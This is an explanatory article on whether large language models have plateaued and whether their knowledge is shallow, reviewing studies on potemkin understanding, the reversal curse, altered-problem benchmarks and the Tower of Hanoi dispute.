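# Have large language models plateaued, and is their knowledge shallow?

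## What is meant by a plateau and by shallow knowledge

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making such predictions one after another. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on LLMs. Critics often claim both that the progress of LLMs has stalled or soon will, and that their knowledge is broad but shallow, consisting of many pieces memorised from the training text and never joined into one picture.

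*Process vs. Product*, a 2023 essay on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, makes three claims that are easily confused. It describes the intelligence of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, as broad but shallow. It adds that useful applications were growing more slowly than people had expected, and it concludes that LLMs are a side track on the way to human-level AI. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. Knowing how developers make a model helps to separate them.

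### How a language model is made

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) give the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer cuts into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with 359, 71 and 66291. As this example shows, the cuts need not follow meaning. The network turns each number into a vector, a long list of values, and adjusts it based on the surrounding text. For example, the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. Finally, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

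Pretraining is the stage in which the model learns to make these predictions well. Developers start with random connection strengths, or weights, so the untrained network might complete "The capital of France is" with "toaster", an example from *Process vs. Product*. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make "Paris" more likely, and repeats the procedure across trillions of tokens. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Nobody has to label the text, because the algorithm can check each prediction against the token that comes next. Developers don't write in facts or rules of grammar either. The model learns whatever it has of these because they help with prediction.

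The quantity that pretraining pushes down is the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words, look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every token and average the results. For a text of N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i*, given the tokens before it)

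The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, 1.39 if the probability was 0.25, and zero if the probability was 1. A text made up of the two uncertain tokens would have a loss of 1.04, the average of the two. Each halving of the probability adds another 0.69, so the loss is large when a model gives almost no probability to the token that actually comes next. This loss is also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.8, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was in effect choosing between. Even an ideal predictor would not reach zero loss on ordinary writing, since "I really like" can continue with "tea" or many other words.

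Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is not much use as an assistant until it has had further training, called post-training. Developers first fine-tune the model on example answers, then apply reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may come from human raters or from a program that checks whether a sum is right or a piece of code runs. Rewards from such programs matter most for reasoning models, which learn to work through intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference reasoning makes with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a line-by-line justification. A reasoning model tried pencil, coffee beans and candle before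 answering "coffee".

How much each stage contributes is in dispute. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) adopts the view that a model acquires many of its abilities in pretraining, and that common post-training methods mostly raise the chance of a good answer at the first attempt. Raschka similarly describes pretraining as supplying knowledge and post-training as giving access to it. Even on that view, post-training can matter a great deal in practice, because a model that succeeds on the first try is much more useful than one that succeeds once in fifty.

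### Memorisation and generalisation

A model could in principle reach a low loss on its training text by storing that text, so developers measure loss on text held out from training. They also remove duplicates from the training data, a step that *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls essential for preventing memorisation. Memorising means storing particular items or their close variants, while generalising means finding a rule that covers new cases. For example, a table of every sum of two numbers below 100 has 10,000 entries and does not include 100 + 1, while the schoolbook method of carrying digits fits on a page and works for numbers of any length.

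Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, makes the contrast exact by measuring descriptions. A hypothesis H captures something real about data D only if stating H, plus whatever details H leaves unexplained, takes less space than listing the data:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here L stands for length, not loss. Pure memorisation is the limiting case, with no compression at all. Freeborn adds that compression alone is not enough for understanding, because a system can also compress by relying on accidental features of its training sample, such as the background in a set of animal photographs.

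Neural networks can memorise their training data. In a 2017 experiment that Freeborn recounts, networks learned completely random labels without a single error, which only memorisation can achieve. But networks of the same kind generalised well when the labels were real. Attacks on LLMs have extracted verbatim passages of training text, though such passages are very rare relative to the models' overall output. Freeborn takes this to mean that successful networks devote a small part of their capacity to direct memorisation, and I see no good reason in this evidence to think otherwise.

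Instead of storing facts by rote, a model might learn genuine rules that each work on similar new cases but have little to do with one another. Freeborn calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis, and treats understanding as a matter of degree. Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would be from tables of where it had been. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse, and Newton derived the ellipse from a law of force. A fractured system has many rules like Kepler's, each covering a narrow range of cases, but no law like Newton's that connects them. Freeborn argues from networks working on geometry, algebra and game dynamics, and deliberately leaves LLMs for separate treatment, so the hypothesis describes what shallow knowledge could be but doesn't establish that LLMs have it.

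### The bag of map pieces

The best-known picture of shallow knowledge in LLMs comes from the AI researcher John Wentworth. In a November 2025 post, *Insofar As I Think LLMs "Don't Really Understand Things"*, he tries to say what seems to him to be missing. He imagines photographing a world map in small patches, putting the photographs in a bag and throwing the map away. A human-like mind would assemble the patches into a map again. On his account, an LLM-like mind keeps the bag. It can chain three or four pictures together to answer a question, but it would never look at the whole and come up with continental drift, and it would not notice if the pieces could not fit together at all.

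Wentworth's evidence is a habit LLMs have when writing mathematical proofs. They define a symbol to mean one thing, then later make an assumption about it that contradicts the definition. Each part of the proof is consistent on its own, but the parts conflict with each other, and the model continues without fixing this. Wentworth's own ideal is to start with an intuitive picture of why a theorem is true and translate it into mathematics, which keeps the parts consistent because they all come from the same picture. The conflicts suggest that the model had no such picture. In that sense, LLMs seem to lack a unified mental model, a single consistent picture of a domain from which separate answers come.

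The post explicitly takes the view of someone wearing a "skeptic hat", and Wentworth doubts parts of it. Wentworth finds it a decent argument that larger models assemble larger consistent chunks and so perhaps end up working like human minds, though the rate of improvement with size looks painfully slow. A possible counterargument is that people notice and repair inconsistencies as they go, without needing a brain three times larger, but Wentworth is not confident of that either. One parent replied that no amount of explaining had taught a three-year-old the difference between a city and a country, while a five-year-old grasped it easily. Some human understanding, too, seems to require a bigger or more mature brain.

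Most of the disagreement under Wentworth's post was about the human side of the comparison. Several commenters replied that people also hold partial maps that overlap and contradict each other, and rarely compare them. One recalled a video game player who advised building a certain item "as soon as possible" and later posted a priority list with that item near the bottom. Millions of people have looked at a globe without thinking of continental drift. Another commenter pointed out that users restart and rewind conversations with LLMs all the time, and that a person who forgot each of a hundred debates before the next would look shallow too.

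These replies do real damage to the idea of a sharp line between human and machine. They do less to the idea that LLMs are worse at joining things up, which some of the same commenters accept. As one of them put it, nobody used to paper maps would fail to reassemble a map torn in two, whereas a robot running on an LLM might fail half the time. All of this is anecdote and guesswork about models of late 2025, on both sides. To get further, the claim has to predict something that a researcher can check, and it does predict three things:

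- A gap between defining and using. If the definition of a concept and the skill of applying it are separate pieces, a model may state the definition correctly and then misapply it. Researchers call the sharpest cases potemkins: misapplications that no human who could give the same explanation would make.
- Failure when surface details change. A model that has stored a problem with its solution, or a rule tied to a familiar wording, should stumble when someone alters the names, the numbers or an apparently minor condition.
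- Answers that contradict each other. Separate pieces have nothing to keep them in agreement, so a model should give incompatible answers to questions that one picture of the domain would settle together.

Each sign can have other causes. A slip in arithmetic can look like a failure to apply a concept, and an altered problem may simply be harder. Keller and Eisenmann also warn against treating cognition as all or nothing and taking a single kind of failure as proof that a capacity is absent. People also vary in these capacities. The relevant measures are how often models show these signs compared with people on the same tasks, and whether newer models show them less. Experiments on small models with known rules add a more direct check, because researchers can compare the model's picture with the true one.

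### Four things "plateau" can mean

A plateau is a lasting fall towards zero in the rate of improvement, and the term makes sense only relative to a measure. The most technical measure is loss. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its base models since GPT-3.5, and its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed loss as a common yardstick for the industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Zvi Mowshowitz observed in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they are almost three years apart. On that reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. Someone watching only the loss would have called those years a plateau and missed the arrival of reasoning models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting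 a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss has fallen much faster since early 2026.

Most people who speak of a plateau have benchmark scores in mind. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, so its scores have little room to rise once models get nearly everything right. Keller and Eisenmann recount that this happened to SQuAD and GLUE, two early tests of language understanding, and soon afterwards to their harder successors. Benchmarks with room left can also show different trends. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began improving faster around the time reasoning models appeared, but one of its four metrics, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed progress at a steady rate. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

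A model's usefulness does not always track its test scores. A model may do better on every test and still make the one mistake that stops a business from relying on it. It may also improve slightly and suddenly become useful. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 as incremental improvements that crossed an invisible threshold, making many harder coding problems solvable. A plateau in usefulness is probably the kind that matters most to users and investors, and it is the hardest to measure.

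The claim that the method has a ceiling is different, because it concerns the eventual limit of progress and is compatible with rapid progress today. *Process vs. Product* attributed the ceiling to training on finished products, such as published books and working programs, without the drafts and debugging that led to them. GPT-4 failed to multiply 3523 by 5573 in all ten attempts. The essay allowed that later models might work through long problems step by step, but expected this to require training on the particular task. Reasoning models now do work step by step, and RL supplies much of the training. Whether that refutes or confirms the ceiling depends on whether "the method" means next-token prediction alone or everything developers now do to an LLM.

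### Why neither claim implies the other

Shallow knowledge describes how a model holds what it knows at one moment. A plateau describes change from one model to the next. All four combinations are possible:

| | Progress continues | Progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge in fragments** | Models gain more pieces and chain more of them together, and scores keep rising | The remaining tasks need the pieces joined, and training does not join them |
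| **Knowledge unified** | A coherent picture grows to cover more domains | The picture is coherent, but data, chips or money run short |

People who accept that LLMs' knowledge is fragmented still disagree about what will happen next. One commenter on Wentworth's post, who works on automated research, accepted the diagnosis and expected LLMs to hit limits on very hard problems, where more scale would help only at an uneconomic price. Another accepted it but thought the missing skills of checking and organising one's own thoughts might be all too easy to add, and so was frightened by how soon powerful AI could arrive.

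Inferring a plateau from shallow knowledge requires assuming that further improvement on the chosen measure depends on joining the pieces of knowledge, and that present training methods cannot join them. Predicting that the plateau is close also requires assuming that models have nearly exhausted the gains possible from unconnected pieces. Wentworth's concession about larger consistent chunks counts against the claim that present methods cannot join the pieces, at least if the chunks keep growing at an affordable cost. Inferring shallow knowledge from a plateau requires assuming that fragmentation caused the stall. A shortage of training text, or a benchmark on which models already score near the maximum, would produce the same flat line.

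## Tests of whether models can use the concepts they define

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, measured how often LLMs define a concept correctly and then misapply it. Developers often report how LLMs score on tests written for people, such as the Advanced Placement (AP) exams taken in American high schools. Readers take a high score to mean that the model understands the subject. The researchers doubted this inference because it depends on an assumption about the kinds of mistakes models make.

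### Why an exam can certify a person and not a model

Someone who understands what a haiku is (a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables) can define it, write one on any topic and recognize one among other poems. An exam can't cover every case, so teachers usually judge understanding from a few answers. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, structured ways. For example, a student who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question exposes the mistake.

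Their formal version starts with interpretations. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that takes any relevant piece of text x and returns 1 if x is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, t, is correct. Let H be the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set S is then a minimal set of questions for which the following is true:

If f is in H, and f(x) = t(x) for every x in S, then f = t.

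So a person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have the right interpretation everywhere, including on questions that nobody asked.

Suppose people interpreted "haiku" in only three ways: correctly, as a poem with a 5-8-5 syllable pattern, or as any three-line poem. A single question would then make a keystone set, because only a student with the correct interpretation would say that a 5-8-5 poem is not a haiku. A model that applied the correct rule but rejected every haiku about winter would also pass this exam. The examiner would have no reason to ask about winter, because no student makes that mistake.

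Such a model has potemkin understanding, meaning that its interpretation matches t on the whole keystone set but differs from t elsewhere. Each x on which it differs is a potemkin, named after Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that human exams are valid for LLMs if LLMs can misinterpret concepts only in the ways people do. If LLMs can also misinterpret them in other ways, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of AP questions should still get about 95% on another sample, but its score no longer supports conclusions about other tasks, which are usually what people want to know about.

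### Defining, then using

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line of a verse rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When the researchers asked it to produce text in that scheme, it supplied words that did not rhyme, and it seemed to recognise this when asked. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of three answers, though a failed rhyme alone would be unremarkable.

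To find out how common such cases are, they chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory (the mathematics of strategic choice) and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They tested seven models: Llama 3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2-VL, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model of the seven. Each model first defined each concept, and the researchers graded the definitions themselves. The models got 94.2% of them right. Wherever a model had given a correct definition, the researchers looked at how it did on three further tasks:

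- Classification. The model decided whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and used the majority verdict of three psychologists as the right answer.
- Generation. The model produced its own instance under constraints. One prompt might ask for an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". Another might ask for a three-by-three game with exactly two Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse.
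- Editing. The model changed an example so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for example by filling in the missing part of a haiku.

The potemkin rates, averaged over the seven models, were 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. The classification rate is on a different scale from the other two. Random guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no classification questions wrong, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing. The average of 0.55 therefore means that models classified about 72% of the examples correctly. Guessing is unlikely to produce a valid sonnet, so the generation and editing rates are plain error rates, and 0.40 means that 40% of the attempts failed.

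### When a model judges its own examples

A model that misapplies a concept might consistently apply a slightly wrong idea of it, like the student with the 5-8-5 haiku, or it might have several conflicting ideas of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models, including the reasoning models o1-mini and o3-mini, write five true and five false instances of each of the 32 concepts. In a separate query, they showed the model each of its own examples and asked whether the example was an instance of the concept. The incoherence score is the share of examples for which the model's answer contradicted what it had been asked to write, again doubled.

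The average score was 0.22, which means a contradiction in 11% of cases. GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61, so each contradicted itself almost a third of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.04, slightly worse than chance. The reasoning models did much better. o3-mini scored 0.03, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04, compared with 0.13 for DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model.

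A second, broader automated test started with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that spans dozens of school and university subjects. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five new questions about the same concept and answer them. It also had to write a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded all the answers, and any grade other than the expected one counted as a potemkin. The average potemkin rate was 0.62.

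| Test | Published rate | Answers that were wrong or contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generating examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judging one's own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grading one's own answers | 0.62 | 31% |

Mancoridis and colleagues call the last figure a lower bound. If the model rejects an answer that it meant to be correct, then either the answer or the grade was wrong, and both reveal a misunderstanding. The test misses any mistake that the model makes both when answering and when grading. But this argument assumes that every disagreement comes from misunderstanding the concept, and a model can also disagree with itself because it slipped in arithmetic or overlooked an error that the prompt had asked it to make subtle. A model that approved every answer would misgrade half of them and score 1, the same as a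 coin toss. Leniency may explain part of Gemini 2.0's score of 0.86, since it rarely contradicted itself about its own examples (0.09).

The two self-judging tests also rank the models very differently. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were by far the least coherent about their own examples but were among the three best at grading their own answers. Reasoning models showed the reverse pattern, with o3-mini at 0.66 on the grading test. If both tests measured how unified a model's concepts are, their results should agree more closely.

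### How far the rates support the claim

The doubled figures are easy to misread. A rate of 0.55 means that models misapplied concepts 27.5% of the time, not more than half the time. Correcting for guesswork is reasonable, but printing the raw accuracy next to the corrected rate would have been clearer. The generation and editing rates were not doubled, so halving them to 20% would understate the failures.

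The lack of a human baseline is a more serious problem. A potemkin is by definition a mistake that no person who gave the same definition would make, but Mancoridis and colleagues did not have people define the concepts and then do the three tasks. They instead give selected examples of mistakes that look inhuman. Some do, but these examples can't show what share of the 40% is of that kind. The constraints in the generation task make this share hard to guess. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every time at generation in game theory, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never failed at generating psychological biases. The game theory prompts could require every number in a payoff table to be different, or fix the exact probabilities with which a player should mix two actions. Many students who can recite the definition of a mixed-strategy equilibrium would probably fail to construct one under such constraints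 on their first attempt.

The labels are also more subjective in some domains than in others. Six of the seven models had their worst classification rates on psychological biases, where the correct label for a Reddit post was the one that at least two of three psychologists chose. A model that disagrees with them may have misunderstood catastrophising, or it may have read the post differently. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 0.82 on the biases, not far from guessing. On game theory, where the answer follows from the numbers, its rate was 0.18, which is 91% accuracy and hardly suggests superficial understanding.

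People can also define concepts they cannot apply, as students often do after memorising definitions for exams. The formal argument depends on a good keystone for humans, and a correct definition alone is a poor one. Mancoridis and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a teacher might not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. They therefore simulated stricter keystones, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and checked whether the model then answered ten more questions correctly. Stricter keystones improved the results only modestly. But ten out of ten is a hard standard, since a model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would meet it only 35% of the time.

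These objections weaken the ABAB case less than they weaken the averages. GPT-4o seemed to recognise the bad rhyme afterwards, so the information was available and the model did not use it while writing. That counts against blaming the tokenizer, which gives the model numbers in place of sounds, or comparing the model to a person deaf from birth, who might explain rhyme correctly and still misjudge which words rhyme. GPT-4o seems not to have checked its answer before giving it, as an attentive person would have. Reasoning models learn to check before answering, which would explain why they were so much more coherent about their own examples, though not why DeepSeek-R1 did worse than DeepSeek-V3 at editing, with failure rates of 52% and 36% respectively.

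### Results from newer models

Nobody appears to have published a re-run of the 2025 benchmark on 2026 models, so its rates describe models available by early 2025. The closest successor, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), shares a researcher with that benchmark. It tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts that the models identified in questions from five benchmarks. As in the 2025 benchmark, a model generates something with a required property and then judges whether its output has it. In one of the 12 tests, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and some models fail to choose that answer when they solve the new question. In another, Gemini 2.5 offered the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example, listed attributes such as being clearly marked, and on the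 second pass denied that the example had all of those attributes.

Mancoridis and Hitzig also correct for guessing:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A corrected agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. When chance is one half, the score equals 1 minus the incoherence score from 2025, so the two can be roughly compared. Across the ten models, corrected agreement averaged 0.89 when the model had to produce a valid example of a concept and 0.67 when it had to produce an invalid one. The mean of the two is 0.78, equivalent to an incoherence of 0.22, which was also the average in 2025. The exact match is a coincidence, since both the models and the concepts changed, but the comparison gives no sign that the gap has narrowed.

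It doesn't establish that the gap stayed the same either. GPT-4o, the least coherent model in 2025, came close to the maximum on several of the new tests of examples and attributes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, did substantially worse on closely related ones. If changing the concepts and prompts can move GPT-4o from last place to near the top, the scores depend heavily on how researchers build the test. The scores also contain some noise. When Mancoridis and Hitzig ran 200 items five times each with identical prompts, an average of 92% of the runs matched the item's most common verdict.

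Mancoridis and Hitzig's main finding is that more self-consistent models repeated more of a set of physician-confirmed medical mistakes, even after accounting for medical exam performance. The comparison covers few models, and within any single model, being more consistent about a concept did not predict more mistakes about it. One possible reason for the link across models is that some tend to accept whatever they are shown, which raises their self-consistency and leads them to accept errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig say more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. Self-consistency is therefore only weak evidence that an LLM has a unified mental model, though contradictions are still evidence against one.

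Other new tests only measure whether models can apply a concept, without asking them to define it. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 puzzles made of coloured grids, based on 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "count". Each puzzle shows three example grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to ten new grids. The best openly downloadable reasoning model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the new grids. Each model got all ten grids right in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

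A model that either grasped each rule completely or missed it completely would score 63% on both measures. If its errors fell at random, it would get all ten grids right in only about 1% of puzzles. The actual result lies in between, which suggests that the model often finds a rule that works for some grids and not for others, as one would expect from fractured understanding. Some of the failures must be slips, however, because a single wrong cell makes a grid count as wrong. Models have also improved quickly on these puzzles. Qwen3-32B, a somewhat larger model from the previous generation, solved only 10.5% of the grids.

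*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to Wentworth's picture of unassembled map pieces. Closed models had to set out rules as a system of axioms, and the researchers graded the content of the rules separately from their organisation. GPT-5.5 got the content right in all five trials, but in three of them the set of rules was bloated or redundant, or lacked the cross-references that the instructions required. Claude Opus 4.7 had no trouble with organisation but failed two of its five trials on content. Five trials per model are little more than anecdotes, and poor organisation may reflect poor writing rather than poor understanding. Still, the results show that the failure Wentworth described can occur in a 2026 model, and that another model from the same year can avoid it.

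### The reversal curse

In an older study, *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can use a simple fact in both directions. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model was right 96.7% of the time when given the description and asked for the name, the order used in training, but 0.1% of the time when given the name and asked for the description. It also failed to reverse facts taught with the name first, giving the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Bigger models, more data, paraphrases and extra facts shown in both orders did not help.

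Researchers usually summarise the reversal curse as a model trained on "A is B" failing to learn "B is A". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that this shorthand is loose, because swapping the terms can make a true statement false, as when "a dog is a mammal" becomes "a mammal is a dog". The proper test uses the inverse relation, so that "Alice's husband is Bob" becomes "Bob's wife is Alice".

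Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parents it had named, it identified the child only 33% of the time. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because GPT-4's training text is unknown and OpenAI may have trained the model to avoid revealing information about private individuals.

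When the prompt contained the fact "A is B", GPT-3 models of every size reversed it with 97 to 100% accuracy. So the models could make the inference, but they couldn't recall a fact from training when asked about it in reverse. Berglund and colleagues suggest that this results from how pretraining works. Training on a sentence that starts with a name makes the model more likely to produce the description after that name, but doesn't train it to predict the name from the description. People also find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but the researchers knew of no human effect as stark.

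The gap between recalling a fact in its original direction and in reverse is smaller among models released in 2025. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 LLMs on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and separated facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. A fact counted as stored if the model could complete it in its original context. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the direction of the source text and 74% in reverse. With reasoning, the gap fell from 9 points to 2. These percentages aren't comparable with GPT-4's 33%, because the facts are different and many of the Wikipedia facts probably appear in the training text in both orders.

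In multiple-choice form, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that models store the association in both directions but have trouble retrieving it. That doesn't quite follow, because a multiple-choice question supplies the candidates. A model asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club can take "Oasis" from the list and check where Oasis first played, which is the direction it learned. Reasoning might work in the same way, by proposing candidates and testing each one in the direction the model learned.

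Work on training methods gives some support to this less flattering reading. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, largely eliminated the reversal curse in small models by hiding parts of each sentence during training, so that the model sometimes had to predict the first name from the rest. When training never hid the first name, accuracy on reversed facts fell to zero. Even in the improved models, the internal pattern for a reversed fact was far from the pattern for the original, and a simple statistical test found no consistent step from one to the other. The models seemed to have stored each fact as two separate entries. However, the largest model had only 4 billion parameters, and the test could have missed a more complicated link. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity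 Bridge*, raised a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 50% by changing only the training data, and they present this as a way to make models learn general rules. Their result counts strongly against treating the curse as a fixed limit of LLMs, but accuracy alone can't show whether the model learned a rule or a second set of entries.

If the two-entry account also holds for large models, reasoning compensates for fragmented storage by joining the pieces each time a question requires it. This makes the answers agree more often but takes computation each time. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models could access 10 to 20% of the facts only with reasoning, although each was a single fact that required no chain of inference.

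## Tests that alter familiar problems

Researchers test whether a model has memorised problems or learned how to solve them by changing a problem's details while keeping the method of solution the same. They may swap names or numbers, reword a question, add an irrelevant fact, or move a sum from base 10 to base 9. They then compare scores on the original and altered versions, and usually take a drop as a sign of memorisation.

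### What a drop in score can show

Suppose a model has memorised a share m of the questions, always gets those right, and solves the others with probability a. If the changes make the memorised answers useless, its score falls from m + (1 − m) × a to a, and so:

drop = m × (1 − a)

If a model has memorised a fifth of a test's questions and can solve 80% of unfamiliar ones, altering the questions lowers its score only from 84% to 80%. A capable model can therefore memorise many questions and still score only slightly lower on the altered test, because it would have solved most of them anyway.

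Scores can also drop without any memorisation. "The author of *Hamlet*" takes one more step to understand than "Shakespeare", and a careless rewording can change the right answer. It also matters which questions the researchers alter. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes an experiment by Erik Arakelyan and colleagues in which six LLMs judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers kept only the sentences that a model had judged correctly and reworded them, for example from "Sweat built up upon his face" to "The sweat had built up on his face". On sentences outside the training data, the models changed up to 58% of their decisions.

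That is a lot of inconsistency for so small a change. But some of the original answers must have been lucky guesses, and guessing correctly on one wording doesn't make a model more likely to guess correctly on another. A model that guessed among the three labels would change two thirds of its answers, so the worst result looks more like guessing than like a memorised answer that failed to transfer.

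### Other number bases, small kiwis and unlikely sentences

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu et al., 2023) tested GPT-4 and other models of its time on familiar tasks with changed rules. For example, 27 plus 62 is 89 in base 10, but 100 in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and both columns carry. Someone who understands carrying only has to carry at 9 instead of 10.

The models did substantially worse on the altered tasks, even when they worked step by step, though they usually still beat chance. The researchers also asked basic questions about the new conditions, in case a model had missed the change. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly but still did worse on the altered tasks. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) concludes from the 11 tasks that the models had some abstract ability but often relied on narrow procedures that don't transfer easily. That seems fair for models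 of 2023, and it resembles Freeborn's idea of fractured understanding. People who grew up with base 10 would also make more mistakes in base 9, but most would reach the right answer with pencil and paper.

In 2024 Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published GSM-Symbolic, which turns 100 school word problems into templates with replaceable names and numbers. Many models did worse when the numbers changed, but GPT-4o scored about 95% either way. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, by up to 65 percentage points. GPT-4o fell to about 63%, and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, to about 77%. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Pupils learn to expect that every number in a word problem matters, so some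 of them would probably subtract the kiwis too. Without scores from people on the same problems, it's hard to say how much of the drop is specific to LLMs.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) kept the rule for each task fixed and varied how probable the correct answer was. One task was to decode a cipher that shifts every letter by the same number of places in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The researchers had predicted this effect because pretraining a model to predict text leads it to favour probable text. The effect differs from memorisation, because a model can favour a likely sentence it has never seen. People similarly rely on what the writer probably meant when they read bad handwriting. When McCoy and colleagues tested o1 in 2024, it did much better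 than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did worse when the right answer was improbable.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple researchers started the best-known argument about these tests with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which altered the size of puzzles and kept their rules the same. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the smaller disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves:

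M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1, which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, 3 disks need at least 7 moves, 8 need 255, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. The same method works for any number of disks, and a program can check every move.

The reasoning models solved small towers, but *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that beyond about eight disks they broke rules, repeated positions or gave invalid sequences. Including the solution method in the prompt did not prevent these failures. The reasoning models also used far fewer tokens on puzzles beyond their limits. Ordinary models often did better than reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The Apple researchers took these results as evidence that the reasoning models lacked a general ability to reason.

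*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test measured whether a model could write out a very long list of moves. This objection is clearly right for the largest towers. If a move takes about ten tokens, 15 disks need more than 300,000 tokens, several times what the models could produce in one answer, so failures at that size don't show whether a model understands the puzzle. But the collapse came at 8 or 9 disks, and 8 disks need only about 2,500 tokens.

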